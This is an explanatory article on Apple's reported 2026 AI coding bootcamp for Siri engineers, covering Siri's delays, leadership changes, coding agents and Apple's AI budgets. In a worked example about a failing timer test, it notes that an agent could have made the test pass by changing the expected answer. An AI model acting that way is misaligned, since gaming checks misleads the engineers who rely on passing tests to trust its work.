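# Apple's AI Coding Bootcamp for Siri Engineers

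## Why the Siri team was under pressure by April 2026

On 15 April 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Apple planned to send fewer than 200 of its Siri programmers to a multi-week "bootcamp" in writing software with AI. Apple was expected to unveil a rebuilt Siri about two months later.

Siri, which Apple first shipped in 2011, is the voice assistant that carries out spoken or typed requests on iPhones, iPads, Macs and other Apple devices. For most of its life it worked as a command system, matching a user's words to one of a fixed set of actions, such as setting a timer or calling a contact, and filling in the details. That design is fast and predictable, but it handles requests that Apple didn't plan for poorly. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. They can interpret almost any phrasing,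 but they may not give the same answer to the same request twice. Much of Siri's trouble after 2024 came from an attempt to run the command system and a language model side by side.

### The promise of June 2024 and the delay

Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, on 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developers' conference. Most of the features were modest, such as tools for rewriting text, notification summaries and custom emoji. The new Siri was more ambitious. It would use personal context, meaning the messages, emails and other information on the user's device, so that someone could ask when their mother's flight was landing without remembering where the flight details were. It would also be aware of what was on the screen, so that if a friend texted a new address, the user could tell Siri to add it to that friend's contact card. And it would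 take hundreds of new actions within and across apps, such as finding Saturday's barbecue photos and sending them to a friend.

A careful reader of Apple's announcement could have noticed that it described some Siri features in the present tense and others in the future. Apple wrote that users "can now" type to Siri, but that Siri "will be able to" find the podcast a friend had recommended, and a line near the end put some features off to "the course of the next year". But the picture captions used the present tense even for actions inside apps.

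Over the following months, Apple shipped the easier parts: typed requests, better handling of follow-up questions, answers about Apple's own products, and a way to pass questions to ChatGPT. It did not ship the three abilities that had drawn the attention. On 7 March 2025, Apple said in a statement to the writer John Gruber that the work would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to release the features "in the coming year" (*Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Daring Fireball, 2025). Gruber took that to mean the next yearly cycle of operating systems. In June, Apple confirmed that it meant 2026 (Spoonauer, *Apple WWDC Interview*, 2025).

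Gruber also explained why the question about the flight is so hard. Siri already knew who "Mom" was, but the new version had to search private mail and messages for a flight, pick the current trip rather than one from 2019, and look up the flight's live status. It had to get all of this right every time, because a wrong arrival time could send the user to the airport at the wrong hour. Robby Walker, who ran Siri at the time, told staff that the technology worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in *14th March 2025* (Willison, 2025).

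A feature can look nearly finished and still fail that often because failures add up across steps. If a request has three steps and each succeeds 93% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds about 80% of the time (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93). At 87% per step, it succeeds about two-thirds of the time. These rates are illustrative, since Apple has published none, but they fit employees' descriptions of an assistant that didn't work even though its pieces worked in isolation. *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI* (Gurman and Bennett, 2025) cites several executives who said that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, put a test version on his own phone some weeks before the planned April 2025 release and was shocked that many of the advertised features did not work, including looking up a driver's license number by voice.

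### Two systems in one assistant

The technical explanation is unusually well supported, because anonymous employees and a named executive gave much the same one. Gurman and Bennett's sources told them that Apple had split Siri's infrastructure in half to get the new features out quickly. Old code kept handling existing jobs, such as alarms, while new code built on language models handled requests that needed personal data. But things broke when engineers merged the code to test everything together. Tom's Guide's *Apple's AI rollout has not gone very smoothly* highlighted an employee's comparison, reported by Bloomberg, to the game of whack-a-mole. Former executives also blamed bugs from joining the two technologies when they spoke to the Financial Times, in a passage that Siegler quoted. They added that OpenAI had avoided this problem by building its voice assistant from scratch. Siri was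 already running on hundreds of millions of devices, so Apple could not easily switch off existing features such as timers while it rebuilt the rest.

Such a design can fail when a request involves both halves. Suppose a user asks for an alarm an hour before Mom's flight lands. The old half handles the alarm and the new half handles the flight, so the software has to detect that the request needs both, pass the right time between them, and recover if either half misinterprets the request. Every new feature adds more of these handoffs.

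Federighi gave his own account in June 2025, in the joint interview with Spoonauer that *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) reported at length. He said Apple had worked on two architectures (overall plans for how a program's parts fit together). Version one was running shortly before the 2024 conference and appeared in the videos shown there. Apple was confident that it could ship this version by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers then spent months extending it to more apps and improving its search, but found that more work would not bring it to the quality Apple wanted. In the spring they moved to version two, a "deeper end-to-end architecture" that Apple had always meant to build eventually. Cult of Mac (2025) read the interviews as an effort to show that Apple had been too optimistic in 2024 but had not deceived anyone.

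Federighi was blunter with Apple's own staff. At a company meeting that August, he blamed the delay on a "hybrid architecture" that merged a system for existing commands with one based on language models, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Apple CEO tells staff AI is 'ours to grab'* (2025). The report describes the replacement as entirely new, but Federighi had told Ulanoff that it was not a fresh start, since version one was "sort of half" of version two. Both descriptions fit if Apple kept the newer half and extended it to the old commands, which is more or less what he told Ulanoff. Either way, the team had to get timers and alarms, which had worked for over a decade, working again on a new foundation.

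The evidence for the managerial explanation is weaker. It comes mostly from former employees speaking anonymously, though two newsrooms gathered it separately. Wayne Ma reported in The Information's *How Apple Fumbled Siri's AI Makeover* (April 2025) that Siri's leaders could not agree on the basic technology. One plan was to run a small language model, nicknamed Mini Mouse, on the phone for simple tasks and a large one, Mighty Mouse, in the cloud for harder ones. The leaders dropped it for a single large model in the cloud, which reversed Apple's earlier effort to move most of Siri onto the device for privacy. More changes of direction followed, and some staff left in frustration. In a passage of the report that Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025) reproduced, more than half a dozen former members of Apple's AI group blamed poor leadership and singled out Walker as lacking ambition and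 unwilling to take risks.

Gurman (2025) also reported, in Bloomberg's *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief*, that people inside Apple thought a lax attitude had slowed the engineering, and that some employees called the AI and machine learning (AI/ML) group "AI/MLess". People who have left a group or compete with it for resources have reasons to be harsh about it. Still, the managerial and technical explanations support each other, because a team that keeps changing its underlying model has to keep redoing the work of connecting that model to everything else.

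### New managers and an outside model

John Giannandrea, who had come from Google in 2018, was in charge of AI during this period, but he lost his responsibilities in stages. On 20 March 2025 Apple told staff that Siri would go to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and would now report to Federighi. *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Tim Cook, the chief executive, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to get products out. Within weeks Rockwell was replacing much of Siri's management with his deputies from the headset team, Gurman reported, and Apple was preparing to take a robotics unit away from Giannandrea too.

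Rockwell was in some ways an obvious choice. According to Gurman and Bennett, he had argued since 2015 that Siri should be far more capable and more central to Apple's products. A January 2026 report by The Information, summarised in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026), said Rockwell was rebuked around 2019 after he proposed an AI-driven interface and criticised the software of Federighi, his new superior, as too conservative. The same summary portrays Federighi as slow to embrace AI. He liked software that behaves the same way every time, and he turned down a proposal to have AI rearrange the iPhone's home screen. He changed his mind about language models after trying them himself, following the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He also watches spending closely, down to teams' fruit baskets, according to heise online's *Federighi and Apple's AI Ambitions*.

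On 1 December 2025 Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would stay on as an adviser before retiring in the spring. Amar Subramanya joined as vice president of AI, after 16 years at Google, where he had led engineering for the Gemini assistant, and a shorter spell at Microsoft. He took over Apple's own language models (the Apple Foundation Models), its machine learning research, and the evaluation and safety of its AI. The reporting lines suggest a smaller job than the one described in *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran* (Smith, 2025), which presented him as the person who would now steer Apple's AI strategy. Giannandrea had been a senior vice president with his own organisation, whereas Subramanya reports to Federighi, as Rockwell does, and other parts of Giannandrea's organisation went to two other executives. From December, Federighi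 therefore oversaw both the people building Apple's models and the people building Siri.

Around the time Siri changed hands, Federighi had asked his teams to look at building other companies' models deep into the product. The outcome was a multi-year agreement with Google, which the two companies announced in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, and would help power "a more personalized Siri coming this year". Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for requests too heavy for a phone. The companies gave no price, but earlier reports had put it at around $1 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* (2026).

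According to MacRumors, Federighi reasoned that an outside model would let Apple finally ship. This reasoning offended members of Apple's own model team, who felt they were being blamed for problems in fitting their models onto devices, which was the software division's job. Some also complained that nobody had told them clearly what the models were for.

More people left that month. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, named four AI researchers: Yinfei Yang, who left to start a company, Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang, who both went to Meta, and Zirui Wang. Four researchers are not many for a company of Apple's size, and as far as the account goes, none of them worked directly on Siri. It also named Stuart Bowers, whose departure matters more here. He was among the most senior executives on Siri, had taken on a larger role in 2025, and reported to Rockwell. He went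 to Google DeepMind when Siri was about to depend on Google's models.

After the Gemini agreement gave Apple access to a strong outside model, the company could no longer blame further delays on the weakness of its own. Most of the remaining work was software engineering. The team had to connect the model to mail, messages, calendars and hundreds of actions in apps, keep private data private, and test all of it. Most of its managers had arrived within the past year, and Apple had promised the release for 2026 after publicly missing the first date. Giannandrea's last days at the company fell in the same week as the bootcamp report because his final stock grant vested on 15 April, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Chief John Giannandrea Departs This Week* (2026). Apple (2026) presented the finished assistant as Siri AI on 8 June.

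### Using AI to write software

By then the Siri team was also behind in using AI to write code, a problem largely separate from putting language models inside Siri. Other groups at Apple were spending heavily on Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, while the Siri team had a "reputation as a laggard inside Apple", according to The Information, as quoted in MacRumors' *Siri Engineers Sent to AI Coding Bootcamp* (2026). Cook had been pressing everyone on this since the August 2025 meeting, where he told employees to deploy AI tools faster and urge their managers to do the same.

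Some accounts of the bootcamp conflated the two kinds of lateness. The Decoder's *Apple sends Siri developers to AI coding bootcamp* explained the course by saying that the team had been slow for years and had fallen behind developments such as ChatGPT. That fairly describes Siri the product, but a course in coding tools would not fix it directly. Cult of Mac's *Why Apple is sending Siri developers to AI coding bootcamp* correctly said that the employees would learn to develop software with AI, not to make an AI. Making one means gathering enormous amounts of text and other data, running it through a neural network on thousands of chips, and adjusting the numbers inside the network until its predictions improve. Subramanya's group does that at Apple, and Google does it for Gemini. A programmer who uses AI to write software needs none of those skills.

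The tools are AI coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These are programs built on a language model that read a codebase (a product's full source code), edit files, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until a task is done.

Suppose an engineer finds that an automated test has started to fail. A test is a short piece of code that runs another piece on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. This one, an invented example, gives the phrase "an hour and a half" to the code that works out the length of a timer. The answer should be 5,400 seconds, and the code returns 3,600. The work might then go like this:

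1. The engineer types an instruction: find out why this test fails, fix the cause, and leave the test itself alone.
2. The agent sends the instruction to a language model, together with a list of actions it can carry out, such as searching the code, opening a file, changing a file or running a command.
3. The model replies with a request to run the test. The agent runs it and sends the result back to the model.
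4. The model requests the file that contains the timer code. After receiving it, the model replies with an edit that adds 1,800 seconds whenever the word "half" appears.
5. The agent makes the edit and runs all the timer tests. The first one now passes, but "half an hour", which used to give 1,800 seconds, gives 3,600.
6. The agent sends this new failure to the model, which narrows the edit to the phrase "and a half". Every test passes, and the agent stops and prints a summary of the change.

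The model only produces text. The program around it carries out the actions and feeds the results back to the model. This feedback distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that writes a few lines of code for someone to paste in.

The fix in the example is still wrong. It adds half an hour whatever the unit, so "a minute and a half" now comes out as 1,860 seconds instead of 90, and nobody had written a test that uses minutes. An engineer who reads the change has a good chance of noticing this, but one who checks only that the tests passed will miss it. The instruction also had to say to leave the test alone, because otherwise an agent could have made it pass by changing the expected answer to 3,600. So the engineer still has to specify the task, review the change, add and run the missing test, and decide whether the result is fit to go into the product, which for a small bug may take longer than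 typing the fix by hand.

Agents also cost money with every use. Providers of language models charge for each token the model reads or writes, a token being a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. An agent uses many tokens because the model retains nothing between steps, so the agent has to resend the whole session each time. If each of 20 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the session is 40,000 tokens long at the end, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 40,000 = 420,000 tokens. Providers usually charge less for the repeated part, but a few hundred engineers running agents all day can still produce a large bill. Some employers set a token budget, which limits how much an employee or team may spend on AI models in a given period.

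How much coding agents could help Siri depends on the kind of problem. A test can check in milliseconds whether Siri set a timer for the right length, because there is only one right answer. When a feature works 80% of the time, there is no single failing test to give an agent. Engineers have to try the feature on thousands of requests, judge which answers were good, and trace the bad ones to the model, the code around it, or unclear input such as an ambiguous email about a flight. An agent can write much of the code for that work, but it cannot decide how many errors are acceptable.

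## What The Information reported, and what it left unknown

Everything known about the bootcamp comes from one article by Aaron Tilley and Amir Efrati, which The Information published behind a paywall on 15 April 2026. At least a dozen other outlets retold the story, but they all relied on that article, so their agreement is not further evidence that it was right. Most people read the story in one of these retellings because of the paywall, and several retellings got parts of it wrong.

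### The claims and who made them

Tilley and Efrati attributed the main claim to unnamed "people familiar with the team", which could mean current employees, former employees or people at a company that works with Apple. These sources told them that Apple planned to send "a significant chunk" of the people working on Siri, a group "in the hundreds", to a multi-week bootcamp to learn to code using AI. They were vaguer in their opening sentence, which refers to "a portion of its Siri programmers".

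The headcount is less well supported. Only "one of the people" gave it, saying the group was "expected to be less than 200". That is a forecast of an upper limit, consistent with a group of 190 or 120.

9to5Mac's *Apple to send Siri engineers to multi-week AI coding bootcamp* (2026), which quoted the article at greater length than most, includes two more figures. The bootcamp would "leave around 60 members of the core Siri development team", and "an additional 60" would work in a group that evaluates how Siri handles users' commands and whether it meets Apple's safety standards. Neither figure is attributed to a particular source in the sentences 9to5Mac quoted.

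The most damaging remark about the team was that it had a "reputation as a laggard inside Apple". People who know the team are well placed to report such a reputation, but it is still an opinion among colleagues. No outlet published how many Siri programmers used AI coding agents, or how that compared with other groups at Apple, so nobody outside the company can check whether the team deserved that reputation.

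Apple's motive is the least well sourced part of the story. Tilley and Efrati wrote that the move "suggests that Apple feels" part of the Siri organization needs to "tune up its skills" because programming is changing so fast. The wording indicates that the reporters inferred this from the plan. The inference is sensible, but many retellings presented it as Apple's stated reason.

If fewer than 200 people were to attend, about 60 were to keep developing and about 60 were to evaluate, the three groups total fewer than about 320 people. Attendees would make up at most about 62.5% of the three groups combined (200 of 320). With 150 attending, the share would be about 56% (150 of 270), and with 100 it would be about 45% (100 of 220). If the team also had managers, designers or others outside these groups, the share of the whole team was lower.

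The share among programmers alone could have been higher. If everyone on the course came from core development, up to 200 of 260 developers, or about three-quarters, would have been away. This figure is more useful for judging the effect on day-to-day work on Siri, but no source has confirmed the assumption about who attended.

### How the story changed in the retelling

MacRumors changed "a portion" to "a large portion", which is reasonable given "a significant chunk" and the arithmetic above. Other changes to the size of the group are harder to defend. AppleInsider (2026) wrote "just under 200", which turns an upper limit into an estimate. Inside Telecom's *Apple Swaps Human Intuition for AI Automation* (2026) dropped the limit, giving the group as "200 employees" and then "around 200 engineers". Cult of Mac wrote that "hundreds of employees" were going to the course. Shopifreaks' *Apple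 is sending hundreds of Siri programmers to an AI coding bootcamp* (2026) makes the same error in its headline but gives the right figure, fewer than 200, in its text. The Times of India's *Just weeks before big Siri launch, Apple may send away dozens* (2026) also has the right figure in its text, but the "dozens" in its headline is too low.

The reports disagree more seriously about whether the two groups of 60 would carry on working during the bootcamp or after it. MacRumors wrote that they would do so "while employees attend the coding bootcamp", and The Times of India understood it the same way. The Decoder wrote, "After the bootcamp, around 60 people will stay on the core development team". *Apple sends Siri developers to AI bootcamp*, from the German technology publisher heise, also said this would happen after the course, and concluded that Apple apparently wanted a smaller and more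 effective team.

If the two groups of 60 were at work during the course, 120 people would look after Siri for some weeks until their colleagues came back. If 60 and 60 were instead the sizes of the groups after the course, Siri would end up with a core team of 60, and The Information did not report what would happen to most of the people who had just been trained. Some members of the two groups could then be people who had attended the course, and adding the three numbers would count them twice.

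The sentence that 9to5Mac quoted favours the first version but doesn't settle the matter. The word "leaves" naturally describes people who don't attend a course, and a few weeks of training do not make a team smaller. But a company can also "leave" 60 people in a team by moving everyone else out, and The Information's headline called the bootcamp the "latest shakeup" for the organization. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pushes Siri engineers into AI coding bootcamp* (2026) gives a third version, in which the rest of the staff "rotate through training" in a loop of learning, building and testing. No other outlet mentioned a rotation.

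Inside Telecom strayed furthest from The Information's report. It wrote that Apple itself "announced" the bootcamp on 15 April, although the plan was leaked, that Apple was "mandating" the use of AI tools, and that the training would take place at the Cupertino headquarters. It also credited The Information with a line about Apple's defence against a shareholder lawsuit. PYMNTS's *Apple Pushes Siri Programmers to Adopt AI Coding Tools* (2026) includes nearly the same words as background, with no link to the bootcamp article. Inside Telecom was probably summarising another outlet's summary and lost track of where each fact came from.

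Smaller errors in the coverage matter to anyone reasoning from the details. The German site Apfelpatient described the multi-week course as "multi-day". 9to5Mac wrote that some Apple teams had "large budgets for Claude Code", while MacRumors wrote that they were spending "large parts of their budgets" on it. A team can have a large budget for Claude Code that is still a small part of its total budget.

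Outlets also disagreed about what the Siri team was slow at. PYMNTS wrote that it had not kept up with parts of Apple that had embraced AI coding tools, and MacRumors made the same point. Shopifreaks described a reputation for "organizational bloat" and trouble keeping pace with competitors, and heise also mentioned bloated structures. Training helps a team that is slow to adopt new tools, but it doesn't fix having too many people or layers of management.

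### What nobody reported

For a story that spread so widely, it contains very little about the course itself. The gaps include:

- **Length and dates.** "Multi-week" could mean two weeks or eight. There were 54 days between the report and the opening of WWDC on 8 June. A four-week course that began at once would have ended in mid-May, while one that began in mid-May would have run past the conference.
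- **Curriculum.** The Decoder and The Times of India wrote that the engineers would learn tools such as Claude Code and Codex. In the passage that 9to5Mac quoted, these two are examples of tools that have upended programming in general. Apple may well have taught them, but the passage does not say so.
- **Teachers.** 9to5Mac noted that it was unclear whether Apple would run the course itself or bring in outside partners or AI companies. iGeeksBlog called it "internal" without explaining how it knew.
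- **Compulsion.** "Sending" people to a course implies that managers decided who went. Nobody reported whether an engineer could decline, or whether the results would count in performance reviews.
- **Selection.** Apple could have picked the people who used AI least, the people whose work could best wait, or whole teams at a time.
- **Completion.** The article described a plan. Whether the course went ahead, how many people finished it and whether they returned to their old jobs are all unknown.

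Apple has not supplied the missing details. It "did not immediately reply" when PYMNTS asked for comment, and heise observed that the company stays silent on such internal matters. Apple would probably have said nothing whether the story was right or wrong, so its silence is poor evidence of the story's accuracy or inaccuracy. As of early December 2026, no outlet appears to have published a later account of the course from Apple or anyone who attended.

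The plan is still quite believable. More than one person described it, it fits what Tim Cook had been telling staff since August 2025, and The Information's earlier reporting on Siri's management largely agreed with what Bloomberg found separately. It is reasonable to assume that the course then took place at the planned size and in the planned weeks, since companies usually hold the training they plan. But this remains an assumption, and a team this close to a major presentation had more reason than most to postpone.

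### Learning a tool and learning to program

A coding bootcamp is normally a short, intensive course that turns beginners into employable programmers. The article's opening played on this by describing Siri's programmers as going "back to coding school" two months before Apple's big presentation. The contrast made the story spread, but it also made it easy to conclude that the people who build Siri didn't know how to write software. Apfelpatient found it remarkable, and revealing about conditions inside Apple, that the company had to train its own developers at all. AppleInsider called the course a "vibecoding bootcamp", after the practice of letting an AI write a program while paying little attention to the code, which would be a bad way for engineers who handle people's private messages to work.

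Learning to use a new tool is different from learning to program. Tilley and Efrati wrote that AI coding assistants allow "experienced software developers" to produce far more code than before. Someone who could have written the code by hand can more easily catch an agent's mistakes, like the one in the timer example. Siri's engineers could be very good at their jobs and still have little practice with agents, which had changed a great deal in the year before the report.

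This reply rebuts the insult but doesn't explain the length of the course. A programmer can install a coding agent and start using it in an afternoon. If the engineers needed several weeks of teaching, either working well with agents takes a lot of practice, or the course covered more than the tools, such as how to reorganise Siri's code and tests so that agents could work on them safely. Both are plausible, and the missing curriculum would show which is closer to the truth.

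Some critics worried more about Siri than about its engineers. Inside Telecom warned that AI-written code could turn Siri into a "black box" whose logic engineers would struggle to check, and that it might work at first and then fail under heavy use. That risk exists wherever engineers approve code they haven't understood. But the reported plan was to teach people to use the tools, and it included no target for how much of Siri an AI should write. The warning applies equally to every other Apple team that was already using the tools.

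### Why Apple might have done it

Retraining is the explanation Tilley and Efrati offered, and the contrast with other Apple teams supports it. If those teams were using agents heavily and the Siri programmers weren't, a course is an ordinary response. Retraining also fits the plan to keep the evaluators at work, since they judge Siri's answers and may write less code. But it doesn't explain the timing. Apple could have waited until after June to address a skills gap that had built up over a year or more, and engineers could have learned the tools on the job a few at a time.

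Others saw the timing of the course as a sign of trouble with the launch. Inside Telecom called it a "last-ditch effort", and Cult of Mac presented it as part of a push to finally finish the new Siri. On this view, Apple was so far behind that it would give up weeks of work from most of its Siri programmers in the hope that they would work faster afterwards. That could make sense only if they sped up soon enough to help with the release. Managers of late projects more often cancel training than schedule it, so Apple could just as well have sent this many people away because the release didn't need them.

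heise drew both conclusions within a few sentences. It took the report as a hint that modernising Siri was a bigger job than expected, and then suggested that the work for iOS 27 might be largely complete, with part of the team already turning to what came next. The second idea is less odd than it sounds. Apple presents its new operating systems in June and releases them in the autumn, with months of public testing in between. By mid-April a team will often have stopped adding features and be fixing what it has, and a small group that knows the code well may do that better than a large one. This is still a guess about Siri's schedule, but it accounts for the timing at least as well as a crisis does.

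Reports from before the bootcamp gave better evidence of trouble. PYMNTS cited a report of 11 February that Apple would delay some Siri features from March to May or September because the software was making mistakes and responding too slowly in testing. According to another report, on 9 March, Apple was postponing a smart home display because it depended on the unfinished Siri. Anyone who believed those reports already had good reason to worry about the launch, and news of the bootcamp added little to it.

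The least charitable remaining explanation is that Apple was reorganizing the team and used the course to set people aside. The headline's reference to a shakeup, the small core team left at work, and two outlets' mentions of bloat all suggest this. The team had also been through a year of new managers. Apple later cut about 100 jobs from its Siri and software teams, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Jobs in Siri, Vision Pro Immersive Video and Gaming Teams*. In November, Levytam (2026) wrote in *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure* that recent Siri layoffs had reportedly hit people who worked on older infrastructure rather than on the newer AI systems.

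None of this connects the people on the course with the people who lost their jobs. The two groups may overlap heavily, if Apple sent the programmers who maintained the old command system, or hardly at all. A company would also have little reason to spend weeks teaching new tools to people it already planned to dismiss, although Apple may not have decided on the cuts by April. A milder version of the idea is easier to believe, in which Rockwell wanted a small group to finish the release and used the same weeks to train everyone else. The course would then be both a reorganization of the work and genuine retraining, and this explanation needs no hidden motive. Telling it apart from the harsher version would require knowing which programmers attended and what jobs they had when they came back.

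## How Apple's own engineers came to use AI coding tools

The Apple engineers who made the Siri team look slow had also started using AI coding tools late. Apple promised an AI coding assistant for 2024 and never released it. By April 2026 some of its teams had large budgets for Claude Code, and by the autumn the company was trying to cut the cost.

### From a chat window to an agent

Swift Assist, the assistant Apple never released, was meant to work inside Xcode, Apple's program for writing, building and testing software for its devices. Apple engineers who tried Swift Assist found that it made up information and could slow their work down, according to MacRumors' *Apple Partners With Anthropic for Claude-Powered AI Coding Platform* (2025), which summarised a Bloomberg report. Apple had also been wary of using AI to create software for its customers.

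Better language models eased that worry. By May 2025 Apple was slowly giving employees a version of Xcode that included Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. An engineer could ask for code in a chat window, and the tool could also test an app's interface and help find bugs.

In September 2025 Anthropic announced that outside developers would get Claude Sonnet 4 in Xcode 26. The model could write code, look for bugs and produce documentation, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it handled requests only one turn at a time. The engineer still had to run the tests and tell it what had failed.

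Apple was also building assistants for staff who don't write code. In November 2025 it gave employees Enchanté, a ChatGPT-like chatbot that can answer questions, proofread, and analyse files on Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work* (2026), relaying a Macworld report, said it offers Claude, Gemini and Apple's own models, and runs either on the employee's computer or on private servers. Apple encouraged staff to use it for everyday work and to treat it as a test platform. Another tool, Enterprise Assistant, is a knowledge hub for corporate employees.

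The private servers matter because Apple is secretive and an agent has to send large amounts of source code to a model. Bloomberg's Gurman said in a January 2026 interview that Apple had custom versions of Claude on its own servers. "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point," he said, as quoted in Christoffel's *Apple 'runs on Anthropic,' says Mark Gurman*. Gurman has many sources inside Apple, but this was a spoken remark without figures, and he was talking about product development and internal tools in general. He also said Apple had pursued a deal with Anthropic before it turned to Google. The talks with Anthropic reportedly failed because it wanted several billion dollars a year.

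Apple dropped the one-turn limit in Xcode 26.3, which it announced on 3 February 2026. Apple's *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex can search documentation, look through a project's files, change its settings, build the app, and check their work by capturing images of the interface. Claude Agent runs on the same underlying software as Claude Code. Developers can also connect other agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools. Apple offered a near-final version of Xcode 26.3 on the day of the announcement, and MacTech's *Apple releases Xcode 26.3 with support for agentic coding* (2026) reported the full release on 27 February.

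Apple demonstrated the change at a press conference, which VentureBeat covered in *Apple integrates Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex into Xcode 26.3* (2026). Jerome Bouvard, an Apple engineer, asked Claude to add a feature that shows the weather at a landmark. The agent examined the project, consulted Apple's documentation, wrote the code, built the app and compared screenshots with the request. One developer at the event said earlier attempts to use agents with Xcode had been "horrible", with constant crashes. Tim Sneath, an Apple executive, replied that an agent could now build the project, detect errors and fix them before presenting the work as finished.

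Bouvard also acknowledged that agents had no direct way to use Xcode's debugger, a tool for inspecting a program while it runs. A developer had to run the debugger and pass on the findings by hand. Agents in Xcode 26.3 were therefore better equipped for code that fails to build than for faults that appear only when a program is running. This gap is relevant to Siri because much of the trouble with it had appeared when engineers ran its parts together. Several agents could work on the same project at once only if the developer opened separate copies of it in different windows.

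By the time of the bootcamp report, anyone who made iPhone apps had been able to use a finished version of these agents for almost seven weeks. Siri's programmers probably had access to the tools that Apple was giving to the public. They may have had less use for them, since part of Siri runs on servers and engineers who write server software often work outside Xcode.

Shortly afterwards, Apple accidentally included files named Claude.md in an update to its Apple Support app, then issued another update to remove them, according to posts collected in *Claude at Apple* (2026). Programmers use such files to give Claude Code standing instructions about a project. The files strongly suggest that people building the app used Claude, but they don't show how much of the code it wrote.

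### The April budgets and the claim about penalties

According to 9to5Mac, The Information's article on the bootcamp reported that AI coding tools were used most heavily in Apple's software engineering organization, among other parts of the company. Siri had been part of that organization, under Federighi, since March 2025. The Siri team was therefore behind close colleagues who reported to the same senior executive, so a company-wide ban or a general shortage of tools is a poor explanation for its slow adoption.

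Two days before that article, the technology site Wccftech published Saleem's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don't Use Enough AI*. Saleem wrote that Apple's global sourcing teams, which are on the business side, had recently received as much as $300 a day in Claude tokens. Teams that used far less than their budget were supposedly more likely to be refused when they asked to replace someone who had left.

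Saleem called this "anecdotal evidence". It came from an anonymous post about a friend's team. Gamereactor's *Rumour* appropriately labelled it a rumour but cited no other source, so it adds no evidence.

Bloomberg's reporting in November gave the anecdote some support. It confirmed that some Apple engineers had a $300 daily limit, but many staff outside engineering had a limit of $100. The sourcing team may have been an exception, Apple may have changed its limits between April and November, or the person posting may have been wrong. Saleem also didn't make clear whether the $300 was for each person or for a whole team, and $300 shared among several people would fit a lower individual limit. Another anonymous post, quoted in *Claude at Apple*, mentioned a friend at Apple who had more than $200 a day to spend on Claude. That fits Bloomberg's figure, but the post didn't give the friend's job.

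The original poster got the number roughly right, which makes it more likely that they knew someone at Apple. But this adds little support to the claim about penalties, which none of the November coverage repeated. Typical spending also makes that claim doubtful. Saleem cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code typically cost $100 to $200 per developer per month with the Sonnet 4.6 model. A budget of $300 a day is about $5,750 a month, so a typical developer would use about 1.7% to 3.5% of it. If Apple punished every team that fell far short of its budget, it would have punished nearly all of them.

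A milder version is more plausible. Before approving a replacement, a manager might ask how much the team was using AI, and a low figure might count against the request. That would fit Cook's instructions to staff, and someone who heard about it second-hand could easily describe it as a penalty. But even this version rests on one anonymous account, which doesn't concern engineers.

### The cuts of autumn 2026

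The evidence for the later cuts is much better. On 4 November 2026, Bloomberg reported, citing people with knowledge of the change, that Apple had lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October. Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026) added that Apple planned further cuts for some engineering teams, possibly to as little as $100.

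Limits outside engineering were already lower, and Apple had considered lowering some teams' limits from $100 to $25. Constantin's *Apple cuts engineers' daily AI budgets as it reins in spending* (2026) reported that "many" staff outside engineering had the $100 limit, while Reuters' *Apple cuts employee AI budgets in cost-control push, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) referred to "some non-engineering groups". Both describe the $25 limit as a possibility. Slashdot's *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget* (2026) is worded less precisely and could be misread as saying that some teams had already been cut to $25.

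Employees who need more than the cap allows can ask senior executives for an exemption. Apple has also told some teams to switch to cheaper models or to ones that run on their own devices, which would save money without reducing how often people use AI. Apple declined to comment, according to Constantin. It did not immediately respond to Reuters, or reply to Kobie (2026) before *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* was published.

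Staff disagreed about how much the cuts mattered. Some told Bloomberg that few people had used their full $300. Others saw the cuts as a sign of wider cost cutting and worried about layoffs, since Apple had cut more than 200 jobs in August and some divisions had hired outside consultants to review their efficiency. John Ternus, chief executive since 1 September, was also pushing for a leaner company. Both reactions can be right, because a cut that saves very little can still reflect management's priorities.

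Over 230 working days, a limit of $300 a day allows each engineer to spend up to $69,000 a year, and a limit of $200 allows up to $46,000. Actual spending can be much lower, and the lower limit saves Apple nothing on an engineer who never spends more than $200 in a day. Suppose an engineer uses $40 of tokens on nine days out of ten and $280 on the tenth, during a big rewrite. The average is $64 a day, or $14,720 a year. Lowering the limit from $300 to $200 affects only the tenth day and reduces the average to $56, which saves $1,840 a year, although the maximum falls by $23,000.

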